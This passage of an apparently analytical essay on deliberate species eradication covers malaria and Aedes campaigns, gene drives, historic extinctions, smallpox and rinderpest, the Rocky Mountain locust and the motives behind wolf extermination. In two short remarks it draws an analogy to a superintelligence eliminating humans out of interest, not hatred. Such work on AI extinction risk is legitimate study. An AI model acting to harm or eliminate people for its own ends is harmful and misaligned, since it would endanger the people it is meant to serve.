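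Brazil and the foundation set up a malaria service the next year, which Soper ran with up to 4,000 workers. They dusted pools with Paris green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae, and sprayed houses with pyrethrum, an insecticide made from chrysanthemums. They also fumigated vehicles leaving the infested area. Each inspector had a fixed district and timetable, and supervisors rechecked his pools. By the end of 1940 the mosquito had disappeared from an area of about 54,000 square kilometres, and it has not become established in Brazil since.

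Soper's discipline mattered, but he also had a favourable target. The mosquito had only recently arrived in a dry region, and it bred mainly in small, sunlit pools near houses, where inspectors could find it. An ocean separated it from the nearest population that could replace it. Later genetic work on preserved specimens identified it as *Anopheles arabiensis*, a close relative of *gambiae* that tolerates dry country.

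A campaign in Sardinia after the Second World War shows how much these conditions helped. The Rockefeller Foundation again supplied money and experts, and workers had DDT, a new and long-lasting insecticide. But the island's malaria mosquito was native and bred in remote mountain streams as well as near villages. Between 1946 and 1950 the campaign failed to eradicate it, yet malaria almost disappeared. Public health officials could reasonably conclude that they could control malaria without eradicating the mosquito.

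### The worldwide malaria programme

In 1955 WHO launched a programme to eradicate malaria from most of the world. It aimed to eliminate the parasite while leaving a smaller population of mosquitoes alive. Its main method was to spray DDT on the inside walls of houses, where many malaria mosquitoes rest after biting.

A malaria parasite needs about 12 days to develop inside a mosquito before the insect can infect anyone. Suppose a mosquito normally has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day. Its chance of surviving 12 days is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28 per cent. If DDT cuts daily survival to 70 per cent, the chance falls to 1.4 per cent. Tripling the daily death rate therefore cuts the share of mosquitoes that live long enough to transmit malaria by a factor of about twenty. If transmission stopped for around three years, most infections in people would die out, and spraying could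 end as long as health workers caught any new cases.

The plan worked in many places with good health services or short malaria seasons. Of 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, most of them in Europe or the Americas. India had an estimated 75 million cases a year in the early 1950s and fewer than 100,000 in 1961. But WHO left most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst, out of the main programme because transmission there was so intense and health services were so limited.

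In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, malaria cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. The government stopped spraying the following year. Mosquitoes and some undetected infections remained, and more than half a million people caught malaria in the epidemic of 1968 and 1969. In India, cases rose again to over six million in 1976. Preventing new outbreaks required trained staff to keep testing people with fevers long after malaria had become rare, and neither governments nor foreign donors paid for enough of this work.

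Mosquitoes had also begun to survive DDT. Entomologists found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece in 1951, and WHO was in a hurry in 1955 partly because it hoped to finish its malaria campaign before resistance spread. Some resistant insects make enzymes that break DDT down. Others have a change in the nerve protein that DDT binds to, so the poison no longer paralyses them.

Resistance can spread fast. Suppose one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, all its offspring inherit the trait, and spraying kills 90 per cent of the others each generation. The ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes then rises tenfold every generation, and after four generations half are resistant. Resistance takes longer to spread in practice, because inheritance is more complicated and many mosquitoes never touch a treated wall. Farmers sped up its spread by spraying the same chemicals on cotton and other crops,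 which exposed larvae in the fields.

Some failures had causes other than resistance. Malaria returned to Ceylon after spraying stopped, and officials did not have to replace DDT until later. In other places mosquitoes rested outdoors, where the insecticide couldn't reach them, or people replastered their sprayed walls. Where resistance did force a change, the replacement insecticides were more expensive and often more toxic. The United States, which had paid much of the international bill, was cutting its support by the mid-1960s. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, accepted that many countries would have to go back to controlling malaria instead of trying to eradicate it.

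*Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* reports that some screwworms resist organophosphate and pyrethroid insecticides. Releasing sterile males still works against these flies, because resistant females still have to mate to reproduce.

### *Aedes aegypti* in the Americas

*Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries yellow fever and dengue, seemed a better target for eradication. It came from Africa and lives close to people, breeding in water jars, gutters and old tyres. While fighting yellow fever in Brazil in the 1930s, Soper found that careful inspectors could clear entire cities of it. But mosquitoes returned from places with weaker programmes, so he wanted to clear the whole hemisphere.

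In 1947 the countries of the Americas agreed to try to eradicate the mosquito, and Soper became head of the regional health organisation that coordinated the work. Inspectors went from house to house, emptied containers or treated them with oil, and later sprayed DDT in and around them. By 1962 eighteen mainland countries and several islands had eliminated the mosquito.

The United States was not among them. It had agreed to the plan but began a serious national campaign only in 1964 and abandoned it a few years later. Americans had a yellow fever vaccine and saw few cases of dengue, so they stood to gain little from the expense. Venezuela and much of the Caribbean also remained infested, and resistance to DDT had spread through the islands since the 1950s. The United States, one of the world's richest countries, was an example of Barrett's problem of the country that does the least.

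Countries that had eliminated *Aedes aegypti* then cut their inspections. Brazil cleared the mosquito by 1958, found it again in 1967 and cleared it a second time, but it returned within a few years. By the end of the century the mosquito had returned to most of its old range, where cities were now much larger. Countries in the Americas reported about 13 million cases of dengue in 2024.

### How a gene drive spreads

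Sterile males die within weeks, so a campaign needs a factory to keep producing them until it ends. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, and in principle it could spread through a population from a single release.

An animal inherits two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes a random one to each of its young. The most studied gene drives contain instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In a mosquito with one copy of the drive, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome that lacks the drive in the cells that make eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, including the drive. Nearly all of the mosquito's eggs or sperm then carry the drive, instead of half.

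If copying never fails and the drive does no harm, a mosquito passes on an ordinary copy of the gene only when it inherited two of them. The share of ordinary copies in the population is therefore squared each generation. Starting at 99 per cent, it falls slowly at first, to 98, 96 and then 92 per cent, but it is 53 per cent after six generations and below 1 per cent after nine. A normal gene that started at 1 per cent and had no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent throughout.

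To shrink a population, researchers put the drive inside a gene that females need to be fertile. A female with one working copy can still breed and pass the drive on, but a female with two damaged copies is sterile. Few females inherit two damaged copies while the drive is uncommon. By the time many females are sterile, most of the population carries the drive.

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a test of this design in *Anopheles gambiae*. The drive targeted *doublesex*, a gene that controls whether a mosquito develops as male or female. Two cages each started with 600 mosquitoes, with the drive in one of every eight copies of the gene. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried the drive, and egg production fell until both populations died out. In 2021 the team reported that populations also collapsed within a year in larger cages, with mosquitoes of mixed ages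 and conditions closer to nature.

An earlier drive had failed because of resistance. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can change the sequence so that CRISPR can no longer cut it. If the altered gene still works, its carriers have far more offspring than other mosquitoes, and the resistant version takes over. The researchers chose a part of *doublesex* that barely varies between mosquito species, because almost any change there seems to stop the gene working. No resistant version took over in the cages, but a test on a few thousand mosquitoes can't rule out a mutation that might occur once among billions of wild ones.

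Cage experiments also can't show how a drive spreads over long distances. In the wild, a drive might eliminate the mosquitoes in one village before it reaches the next, and mosquitoes without the drive could then move into the empty area and breed. In some computer models, this cycle repeats for years, and neither the drive nor the species disappears. A drive may therefore greatly reduce a species over a large region without eradicating it.

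### Field plans in Africa

By late 2026 nobody was known to have released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria, an international research group led from Imperial College, had come closest to a trial of the suppression method. It planned to release a series of insects with less powerful modifications before moving on to gene drives. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified males in a village in Burkina Faso. In August 2025 it released fertile modified males that fathered mostly sons but carried no gene drive.

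Within two weeks of that release, Burkina Faso's military government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. Local campaigners had long opposed it, objecting to unknown ecological effects and to foreign funders who they said were experimenting on Africans. Target Malaria said it had followed national rules and had approval for the release. The project lost political support, the last of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions, before it could try a gene drive, although its insects had not failed any test. It still had partners in Uganda and Ghana.

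A Tanzanian project is taking another approach, which would target only the malaria parasite and let the mosquitoes survive. In December 2025 scientists from the Ifakara Health Institute, Imperial College and other institutions reported that they had made modified *Anopheles gambiae* in a secure laboratory in Tanzania. The mosquitoes produce two substances that slow the parasite's growth, and these worked on parasites taken from infected local children. The scientists kept the added genes separate from the component that would make them spread, so the insects could not start a gene drive on their own. They have considered islands in Lake Victoria for a future field trial.

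The *Aedes* campaign depended on every country's cooperation, because one reluctant country could undo its neighbours' work. Either kind of gene drive could cross borders without anyone's permission, so one country could make the decision for all its neighbours. Neighbouring governments would therefore have reason to demand a say before the first release, including on whether anyone should deliberately eliminate a species.

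## How few species have been wiped out on purpose

People have rarely tried to eliminate a species everywhere, and have succeeded even less often. Perhaps three animal species have died out largely because people saw them as a threat and killed them, and for two of them other causes may have mattered just as much.

### Four predators

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped, dog-like marsupial. It disappeared from mainland Australia about 3,000 years ago, according to *Letting the 'cat' out of the bag*, but survived in Tasmania, where British settlers blamed it for killing sheep. A wool company began paying for dead thylacines in 1830. In 1886 Tasmania's parliament voted 12 to 11 to offer a bounty as well, and the government paid about 2,180 claims between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in September 1936, two months after the government gave the species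 legal protection.

*Reconstruction of the Cortical Maps of the Tasmanian Tiger* attributes the thylacine's extinction directly to the bounties and indirectly to the loss of habitat to farming. Other researchers have suspected disease. Bounty claims ran at around 100 a year until 1905 and then fell to two in 1909, which looks more like an epidemic than gradual overhunting. Captive thylacines also suffered from an illness resembling distemper. But *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* points out that this evidence is anecdotal. It is also hard to check, because the genetic material of distemper viruses probably does not survive in museum skins or bones. *Limited Genetic Diversity Preceded Extinction of the Tasmanian Tiger* documents low genetic diversity in thylacines, which may have made them more vulnerable to disease.

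Thomas Prowse and colleagues tested whether disease was needed to explain the thylacine's extinction. *Metamodels for Transdisciplinary Analysis of Wildlife Population Dynamics* describes their computer model, which included thylacines, the kangaroos and wallabies they ate, and the sheep that competed with this prey for grass. In their 2013 results, a model of thylacines alone reproduced the extinction only under strong assumptions, such as a very high kill or a small starting population. Once the model included the loss of prey, thylacines died out easily without disease. This doesn't rule out an epidemic, but it suggests that deliberate hunting and the unintended effects of sheep farming could together have destroyed the thylacine.

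The Falkland Islands wolf, a fox-like animal also called the warrah, was the only land mammal native to the Falklands. It had so little fear of people that, according to Charles Darwin, cattle herders killed it by holding out a piece of meat in one hand and a knife in the other. Darwin, who visited in the 1830s, predicted that it would soon be extinct, like the dodo, and by 1876 it was. Fur hunters had killed some of the wolves, and sheep farmers had poisoned others as a threat to their flocks. Nobody knows which group killed more. The farmers may also have misjudged the threat, since by one account the sheep mistook the wolves for dogs, panicked and ran into bogs.

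The clearest case is the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey that lived only on the Mexican island of Guadalupe in the Pacific. It sometimes ate young goats, so goat herders shot and poisoned it. The bird was common across the island in 1876, but visitors in March 1897 found only one. In December 1900 a collector, Rollo Beck, came across 11 and took nine as scientific specimens. They were so tame and easy to find that he apparently thought the species was still common. The herders had deliberately brought the caracara close to extinction, but Beck may have killed the last ones without meaning to wipe out the species. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of feral goats were stripping the island of its plants.

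The Caspian tiger is a weaker case because it was not a separate species. It lived in reed beds and riverside forests from eastern Turkey to western China. Russian soldiers hunted it in Central Asia, and officials paid bounties for it. Settlers also cleared the reed beds to grow cotton, which left the tigers with less cover and fewer wild boar to eat. It probably died out in the second half of the twentieth century. In 2009 researchers reported that DNA from museum specimens was almost identical to that of the Amur tiger, which survives in the Russian Far East. On that evidence, people wiped out a population that Amur tigers could replace. Kazakhstan imported two captive Amur tigers in 2024, hoping to release their young.

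A generous count might include the Carolina parakeet, which American farmers shot for eating fruit. But people also killed it for its feathers, caught it for the pet trade and cut down the forests where it lived.

The thylacine, the warrah and the caracara all lived only on islands where people raised livestock, so farmers could cause a worldwide extinction without intending one, just by clearing the animal from their own island.

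### Smallpox and rinderpest

People have deliberately eradicated a threat worldwide twice. Both threats were viruses, so neither counts as an animal species wiped out on purpose.

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 WHO began an intensified campaign in which health workers searched for people with the rash, isolated them and vaccinated everyone around them. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

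Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s. Vaccination cleared it from most countries during the twentieth century. The last stages depended on a vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration, so local people could carry it to remote herds. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the international agencies for food and animal health declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

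Both viruses could persist only by infecting new hosts, because their victims died or became immune within weeks. No wild animal could sustain either virus for long once people or cattle were immune. Each virus died out once vaccinators had broken every chain of infection, so vaccinators did not have to find the last survivors, as the goat hunters did.

Neither virus is strictly extinct, because laboratories kept samples. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold smallpox virus. Governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction, mainly so that scientists can use it to develop tests, vaccines and drugs. Several laboratories also kept rinderpest virus. Britain's Pirbright Institute destroyed its archived stocks in 2019, but first recorded their genetic sequences, which scientists could in principle use to recreate the virus.

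The Guinea worm could become the first animal that people deliberately drive extinct through a worldwide campaign. Only 15 people were known to have caught it in 2024, but it also infected several hundred animals that year, mostly dogs, so curing and protecting people will not be enough to eradicate it.

### What caused the other extinctions

By July 2019 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which maintains the standard list of threatened species, had recorded 873 extinctions since 1500, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). The true number is certainly higher, because the IUCN had assessed only about 106,000 of the roughly two million named species. The unrecorded extinctions are probably mostly of insects, snails and other small creatures that nobody was trying to kill, so the share of extinctions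 that people intended is likely even smaller than the recorded cases suggest.

Introduced species contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, which makes them the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and farming. They are also one of the main causes of bird extinctions, along with hunting and farming. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links them to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies, most often because they ate the birds. People introduced many of these predators deliberately, but not to exterminate birds.

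Hunters who caused extinctions were often after food or fur. Steller's sea cow, an enormous relative of the dugong, lived around islands in the North Pacific. European sailors first described it in 1741, and crews hunting for furs killed it for meat. It was extinct within about 27 years. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* cites it as a large sea animal that died out quickly from overhunting.

The thylacine, the warrah, the caracara and the Carolina parakeet make up about half of 1 per cent of the 782 animal extinctions. Even this figure overstates the share that people intended, because it counts all four as wholly deliberate. But counting extinct species leaves out most of the deliberate killing, such as that of the wolves of England and Hokkaido, because wolves survived elsewhere.

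Even a few extinctions could wipe out whole families of living things. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that ten families had died out in the last 500 years. The thylacine was the last member of its family.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

In the summer of 1875, a swarm of Rocky Mountain locusts flew over Plattsmouth, Nebraska, for five days. Albert Child, a local doctor, timed the insects and telegraphed nearby towns to learn how far the swarm extended. He estimated that it was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide, which would make it larger than California. Some estimates put the number of locusts at 3.5 to 12.5 trillion, or roughly 7 to 24 per square metre. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, who tells the story in High Country News, gives a figure of 10 billion, but that must be too low, since it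 would mean one locust for every 50 square metres.

The locusts ate crops, leather, laundry and the wool on living sheep. They caused about $200 million in crop damage between 1873 and 1877, and soldiers handed out food and clothing to ruined families.

Farmers fought the locusts with fire, floods, dynamite and "hopperdozers", horse-drawn devices that knocked jumping locusts into a pan of poison or fuel. In 1877 Nebraska required people aged 16 to 60 to spend at least two days killing locusts at hatching time or pay a $10 fine. Missouri offered $1 for a bushel of locusts in March but only 10 cents in June, which rewarded people for catching the insects before they had eaten much. Congress created a commission of entomologists to find a solution. None of these measures had much effect on the number of locusts.

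Yet the locust was almost certainly extinct within thirty years. Collectors caught live specimens in Manitoba in 1902 and reported three more from Colorado in 1904, but nobody has confirmed one since. The IUCN declared the species extinct in 2014.

Lockwood argues that the locust went extinct because it depended on a much smaller area than its swarms covered. Locusts that hatched on the prairie usually did badly, and the swarms died away after a few years. Between outbreaks the species survived in river valleys in and near the Rocky Mountains, perhaps on no more than 3,000 square miles of suitable soil, about 1.5 per cent of the area Child calculated for the 1875 swarm. Settlers wanted the same valleys for farming. They ploughed and irrigated the ground where the locusts laid their eggs, let cattle and sheep graze along the streams, and removed the beavers.

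Lockwood got the idea from the monarch butterfly, which spreads across North America in summer but gathers in a few Mexican forests in winter. Loggers could destroy those forests in weeks. He calls the locust's extinction "a complete accident", even though it was the greatest success in the history of agricultural pest control. In *A little history on the Rocky Mountain locust* (Feidt, 2002), he also says it was the only pest species humans had driven to extinction. That is true only if "pest" excludes predators of livestock, such as the caracara.

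His theory fits the timing and the places where farmers settled, and other evidence weakens some alternatives. In a Wyoming glacier, Lockwood's team found 130 largely intact locusts from a swarm of the early 1600s. The ice layers held evidence of outbreaks over several centuries, so the locust had survived many earlier collapses. *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper* (2004) found considerable genetic variation in specimens from museums and glaciers, which makes inbreeding an unlikely cause.

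But nobody surveyed the valleys while the locust was disappearing, and damage to the soil may not be the whole explanation. If it were, some locusts should have survived in the valleys near Yellowstone that farmers had never ploughed or grazed. Lockwood and his students searched those valleys in the 1990s and found none. *The fate of the Rocky Mountain locust, Melanoplus spretus Walsh*, a later paper by Lockwood, considers the possibility that the locust lived as a network of small populations. If such populations sometimes die out and insects from neighbouring valleys replace them, farming most of the valleys could have doomed the locusts in the rest. This would explain the empty valleys, but it remains a hypothesis.

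In either version, farmers destroyed the locust unknowingly, in the valleys where it was vulnerable. Their deliberate attacks were on the plains, where it was too numerous to defeat.

### Why the count is so low

People may have deliberately wiped out few species because they seldom wanted to, because they lacked the means, or because removing the animals locally was enough.

The best-supported explanation for why people have deliberately wiped out so few species of mammals and birds is that removing them locally was enough. American ranchers wanted wolves off their grazing land and gained nothing from killing wolves in the far north of Canada. The people who cleared islands of rats, cats and goats did not need to kill the many that lived elsewhere.

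People's ability to wipe out a species also mattered. For about a century, New Zealanders collected bounties on the kea, a parrot that sometimes attacks sheep, and killed perhaps 150,000. The kea lives only on the South Island, yet it survived, probably because hunters couldn't easily reach much of its mountain habitat.

Lack of ability is a larger part of the explanation for insects. Nineteenth-century farmers would surely have been glad to exterminate the locust, but they didn't know where it was vulnerable. Soper wanted to clear *Aedes aegypti* from a whole hemisphere but failed. Lack of ability is the only obstacle that greater ability would remove, so the small number of species wiped out on purpose is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent, such as a superintelligence, would do.

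There is less evidence that people were unwilling to cause extinctions. Tasmania protected the thylacine only when it was too late, and governments kept the smallpox virus because it was useful. Most species don't bother people enough for anyone to want to exterminate them. When people had a reason to exterminate a species but didn't try, it is hard to tell whether they objected to extinction or thought it impossible. Gene drives may provide a better test, because they could make it possible to eliminate some mosquito species that people have good reason to want gone. Target Malaria says it wants to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes, not eradicate the species.

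## Interest or hatred: what moved the people who did it

One winter morning in 1814, an Ohio farmer found three wolves in a pit trap he had dug. Wolves had taken a colt and nearly all his sheep. He jumped in with a knife while they cowered, cut their hamstrings, lifted them out one at a time for his dogs to attack, and then shot them. He said he was "paying them off in full". *How the Wolf Became Bad* (Lehman, 2006) retells the story from *Vicious*, the historian Jon Coleman's 2004 book on Americans and wolves.

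The farmer's losses explain why he dug the pit, but not why he set dogs on the wolves when he could have shot them from the edge. People often claim that humans exterminate pests to protect themselves and their property, not out of hatred. To test this, we need to ask separately why a campaign began, why it continued until the last animal was dead, and how people did the killing. This matters for the comparison with AI because a superintelligence might have nothing like hatred.

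### Why the campaigns began

Wolves seldom endangered the colonists themselves. Thomas Morton, an English settler, wrote in 1637 that wolves ran from a man like a frightened dog. But colonists let their livestock graze at the edges of settlements with little protection, and the colonies would have failed without the livestock, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*.

Later evidence also suggests that people killed wolves more to protect livestock than to protect themselves. According to Barry Lopez's *Of Wolves and Men* (1978), as quoted on Goodreads, the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson tried to trace virtually every report of a wolf killing a person between 1923 and 1936, and those he followed up turned out to be fiction or gross exaggeration. Lopez adds that rabid wolves had attacked people, and that people who denied that healthy wolves had ever killed anyone in North America were ignoring Inuit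 and Native American victims.

Safety played a larger part in the campaign against coyotes. The Sunday Oregonian (1921) reported that rabid coyotes came into western settlements and attacked livestock and people, and that the alarm helped the Biological Survey build up its force of hunters.

The Mormon settlers of Utah had a more basic interest at stake, because they nearly starved in their first two years. On Christmas Day 1848 they began a two-month hunt for the "wasters and destroyers" of their grain, poultry and livestock. *A House Divided* (Monson, 2006) gives the final count, which included 1,192 foxes, coyotes and wolves; 530 magpies, hawks and owls; and 1,026 ravens, which a special hatred of wolves would not explain.

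The settlers may still have misjudged what was killing their animals. Historians who read their diaries think bad weather and poor feed probably killed more livestock than wolves did. Later ranchers made a similar mistake. By about 1900 people had shot most of the West's deer, elk and bison, while the number of cattle and sheep in Utah had grown from under 100,000 in 1870 to over 4.1 million. Wolves switched to eating livestock, and ranchers concluded there were more wolves.

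Lopez saw hatred behind such errors. Ranchers also lost money to weather, disease, thieves and changes in the price of beef, but in his view they made the wolf their scapegoat and "an object of pathological hatred". This is only partly convincing. Ranchers could shoot wolves but could do nothing about a blizzard, so it made sense to concentrate on wolves even if they caused only a small share of the losses. They may have exaggerated that share without hating wolves, and they might have killed them even if they had known the true figure.

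Stockmen asked for public money by citing their losses. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that predators had cost them $20 million to $30 million a year before the federal campaign. That estimate may be as unreliable as the Montana stockmen's figures, but people who exaggerate their losses to a legislature presumably expect legislators to care about money.

Grazing policy gave the government an interest too. In 1906 the Forest Service began charging ranchers to graze animals in the national forests, and that year it brought in the Biological Survey to help clear wolves from cattle ranges. Michael Robinson wrote *Predatory Bureaucracy*, a history of the Survey and its campaign against wolves. In a statement published by the Center for Biological Diversity, he says the Forest Service began killing wolves to win ranchers' favour.

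*Property in Wolves*, a law review article, finds that eradication laws also encouraged private ownership of land. A wolf pack threatens every herd in a district, which gives farmers a reason to own and guard land together. Once the public paid to remove the wolves, a farmer could more safely keep animals on his own. The article suggests that cultural preferences shaped these laws alongside economic interests.

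Some hunters killed wolves for their skins rather than out of hatred. In Yellowstone, freelance hunters laid out carcasses poisoned with strychnine. By 1880 the park's superintendent was reporting that its wolves and coyotes had nearly been exterminated because their hides were valuable and they were easy to poison.

### Cruelty to wolves

The best evidence for hatred is what people did to wolves they had already caught. In *Americans' Brutal Near-Extermination of the Wolf*, an interview with Guterman, Coleman discusses people who dragged wolves behind horses and hid fishhooks in meat to pierce the wolves' guts. A review of his book in *The Christian Century* adds that people set captured wolves on fire, or wired their mouths and genitals shut and released them.

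Pain alone is poor evidence of hatred. Strychnine and brodifacoum both kill painfully, but people chose them because they work. The fishhooks may also have been a cheap way to kill pups near a den. But people who dragged a captured wolf behind a horse must have wanted something besides its death, because dragging it took time, could ruin a valuable skin and did not protect any sheep.

Coleman thinks settlers killed wolves to feel in control. He told Guterman that settlers often found that new land did not live up to its promise, and killing a wolf was a way to "restore some kind of order". He also blames folklore. In a common story, wolves close in on a lone traveller at night, and he escapes by his wits or because help arrives. Coleman reads the circle hunt as this story in reverse, with people once again eating animals. Neighbours surrounded a stretch of forest, walked towards the middle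 and killed every wild animal they had trapped, and afterwards they often held a feast paid for with the wolf bounties.

This may explain why communities enjoyed killing wolves, but it less easily explains why one man would wire a wolf's mouth shut. The Christian Century's reviewer concludes that Coleman fails to explain why people insisted on torture. Coleman's evidence comes partly from travellers' accounts and local histories, which tend to record memorable incidents, so nobody knows what share of wolves people tortured. But the cases are too many and too similar to blame on a few unusually cruel people.

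Coleman's bounty records suggest a more practical motive for much of the killing. Most people who collected bounties in Ohio were full-time farmers, and they killed wolves mainly during spring planting, when farmers were busiest but wolves were easiest to kill. If they had hunted mainly for enjoyment, they would have waited for winter, when they had more time, as they did for the circle hunts.

Barry Lopez wrote that Americans killed hundreds of thousands of wolves, "sometimes with cause, sometimes with none" (quoted by Andrews in *How Barry Lopez Got Me Through a Backcountry Winter*). He called the irrational fear of the beast "theriophobia".

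### The Custer Wolf

In January 1921 the Department of Agriculture announced the death of a wolf that ranchers blamed for killing $25,000 worth of cattle and horses around Custer, South Dakota. Over nine years the bounty on it had risen from $100 to $500. In March 1920 the department sent a hunter, H. P. Williams, with orders to stay until he caught the wolf. Williams shot two coyotes that followed the wolf and seemed to warn it of danger. He then set traps, but the wolf escaped them several times. Williams shot it on 11 October, after it had broken a trap loose and run three miles with it.

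Dixon Merritt, a press officer, poet and humorist, wrote the announcement, *World's Greatest Animal Criminal Dead* (1921), which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has archived. He called the wolf "the cruelest, the most sagacious, the most successful animal outlaw" of the range, and claimed that it killed "in atrocious ways for the mere sake of killing". He also repeated a rumour that it was half mountain lion, with "the cruelty of hell". The wolf weighed 98 pounds, less than an average male. The quotations are in Live Science's *The Weird Tale of a Larger-Than-Life Wolf That Outran the Law, Almost*.

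Hundreds of newspapers printed Merritt's story, according to Cowboy State Daily's *How The Custer Wolf Got The Best Of A Famed Outlaw Hunter* (2025). One of them, the Daily Herald (1921) of North Carolina, described the wolf as having all the qualities of a werewolf.

Merritt plainly enjoyed his villain, though the story sounds like an expression of hatred. "He loped through every kind of danger and spurned them all," Merritt wrote. Other U.S. Department of Agriculture stories have the same tone. In *"Old Three Toes" Turns Them Up* (1922), the title coyote is the strongest, fastest and wisest of a superior breed, produced by the methods people had used to destroy it. *The Bear* (1921) tells of the shooting of a sheep-killing bear as a comic bedtime story.

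These stories are better evidence of what newspapers would print than of what hunters felt. Merritt portrayed the wolf as a criminal and the hunter as a policeman, which was useful to an agency that needed money from Congress. The Sunday Oregonian reports that the Biological Survey first hired the local men with the greatest reputations. The Survey then found that some had earned their reputations by telling good stories, and began to demand proof that a man could catch animals.

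The hunt also made financial sense. Losses of $25,000 over nine years come to about $2,800 a year. At the department's usual wages of $75 to $150 a month, Williams's seven months cost between $525 and $1,050. Even if ranchers had claimed twice their true losses, killing the wolf would have saved more than his wages within a year. Before he came, some ranchers had resigned themselves to losing livestock to the wolf for as long as it lived. Forty years later, Williams still spoke of his great respect for it.

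Coleman found the same attitude among other government hunters. They told stories about the last wolf in a district, often giving it a name and a noble character, and described themselves mourning over its body. These salaried men admired wolves, but they finished much of the killing that angry farmers had begun. Coleman attributes the change in attitude partly to the fact that the Ohio farmer had lost his own sheep, while government hunters were protecting other people's.

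### Why the hunters did not stop sooner

If each wolf really destroyed $1,000 worth of livestock a year, ranchers had good reason to want the last ones dead, especially since survivors could breed. Sport hunters had a similar argument. Aldo Leopold, a forester who became one of America's best-known conservationists, campaigned in his youth for New Mexico to eradicate its wolves and mountain lions. As Monson recounts, Leopold later explained that he had thought fewer wolves meant more deer, so no wolves would mean a hunters' paradise. He also remembered that he and his friends "had never heard of passing up a chance to kill a wolf". By then they killed wolves out of habit, without weighing the costs and benefits each time they saw one.

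The Survey had its own reasons to keep killing predators. According to a High Country News review of *Predatory Bureaucracy*, its biologists were at first mostly interested in studying stuffed birds, and pressure from ranchers turned it into an agency for killing predators. Robinson says that it kept adding species to the list of animals to wipe out and collected money for the work from states, local governments and private associations. Other federal workers spread poison for the prey animals that predators would otherwise have kept down, so killing predators may have created more work.

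Robinson is not a neutral historian, because he has worked for wolf recovery at the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, since 1997, according to the Conservation History Association of Texas (2024). But Mastroni, who thinks it too simple to call the Survey either strong or weak, also says it needed the ranchers' lobbying to keep its predator control going. On either account, the Survey had a reason to keep killing predators regardless of how much damage the animals were doing.

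Ranchers' interest, rather than the Survey's own, probably explains why the Survey tried to kill every wolf. An agency paid to kill wolves should want a few to survive, like the bounty hunters who spared pups. But the Survey would still have work without wolves, because its hunters were killing coyotes in far larger numbers. Killing the last wolves also gave it good publicity. The department's *Notorious Wolf Den Cleared Out by Government Hunters* (1921) reported that hunters had cleared part of Montana so thoroughly that cattle were grazing safely high in the mountains. The Survey's own interest helps explain why the campaign against predators continued after wolves had become scarce.

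### Insects and enemies

Campaigns against insects and island rats show much less sign of hatred. The entomologist L. O. Howard, who headed the federal Bureau of Entomology, argued in *The Insect Menace* (1931) that the world needed new foods, birth control and less waste, and that the greatest waste was letting insects eat crops. Knipling wanted to eliminate the screwworm because it harmed cattle, and his method let the flies live out their lives but kept them from having offspring. The RSPB poisoned Henderson's rats because they ate seabird chicks. Officials in New Zealand have considered how to eradicate the kiore while acknowledging that some Māori treasure it.

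Yet during the First World War, Howard called for "warfare against insect life" and more money for his bureau, while another entomologist wrote of "fifty billion German allies" eating America's crops, according to In These Times' *Beating Swords into Plowshares, Poison Gas into Pesticides*. Howard may have disliked insects, but the war also gave him a good way to ask for funds.

In *War and Nature* (2001), the historian Edmund Russell argues that pest control and chemical warfare helped each other grow. They shared chemicals and research. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve gas. The American army used DDT against lice and mosquitoes in the Second World War, and manufacturers sold it to farmers afterwards. Outside Denver, waste from nerve gas and pesticides poisoned the same piece of land.

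Americans also used the word "exterminate" for both insects and human enemies. It comes from a Latin word that meant driving something beyond a boundary and, by the fourth century, could also mean destroying it completely. In 1945 a magazine for US marines printed a cartoon, "Louseous Japanicas", that drew the Japanese as a louse. Russell points out that insects were useful to propagandists because people thought of them as trivial.

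People described insects as enemies to make pest control seem urgent. Wartime propagandists also compared human enemies to insects, to make killing them seem acceptable. This comparison works because most people think killing a louse needs no justification, whether or not they hate lice. If the usefulness of defeating Japan had been enough to remove every scruple about killing Japanese people, propagandists would have had less need to compare them to insects.

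### Hatred and moral concern

Most people feel neither hatred nor moral concern for a mosquito. Hatred here means wanting an animal to suffer or die as an end in itself, and moral concern means considering its suffering or death bad.

We can add this distinction to the cost rule. Let N be the number of animals a campaign kills, and let w be the cost, in dollars, that the people deciding assign to each death. If the alternative to eradication is something that kills no animals, such as a fence, eradication is worthwhile when

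E + wN < p(c + d)/r

Someone who hates the animals has a negative w, because they count each death as a benefit, and they may pay for a campaign that costs more than it saves. If they are indifferent, w is zero and the rule is unchanged. If they have moral concern for the animals, w is positive.

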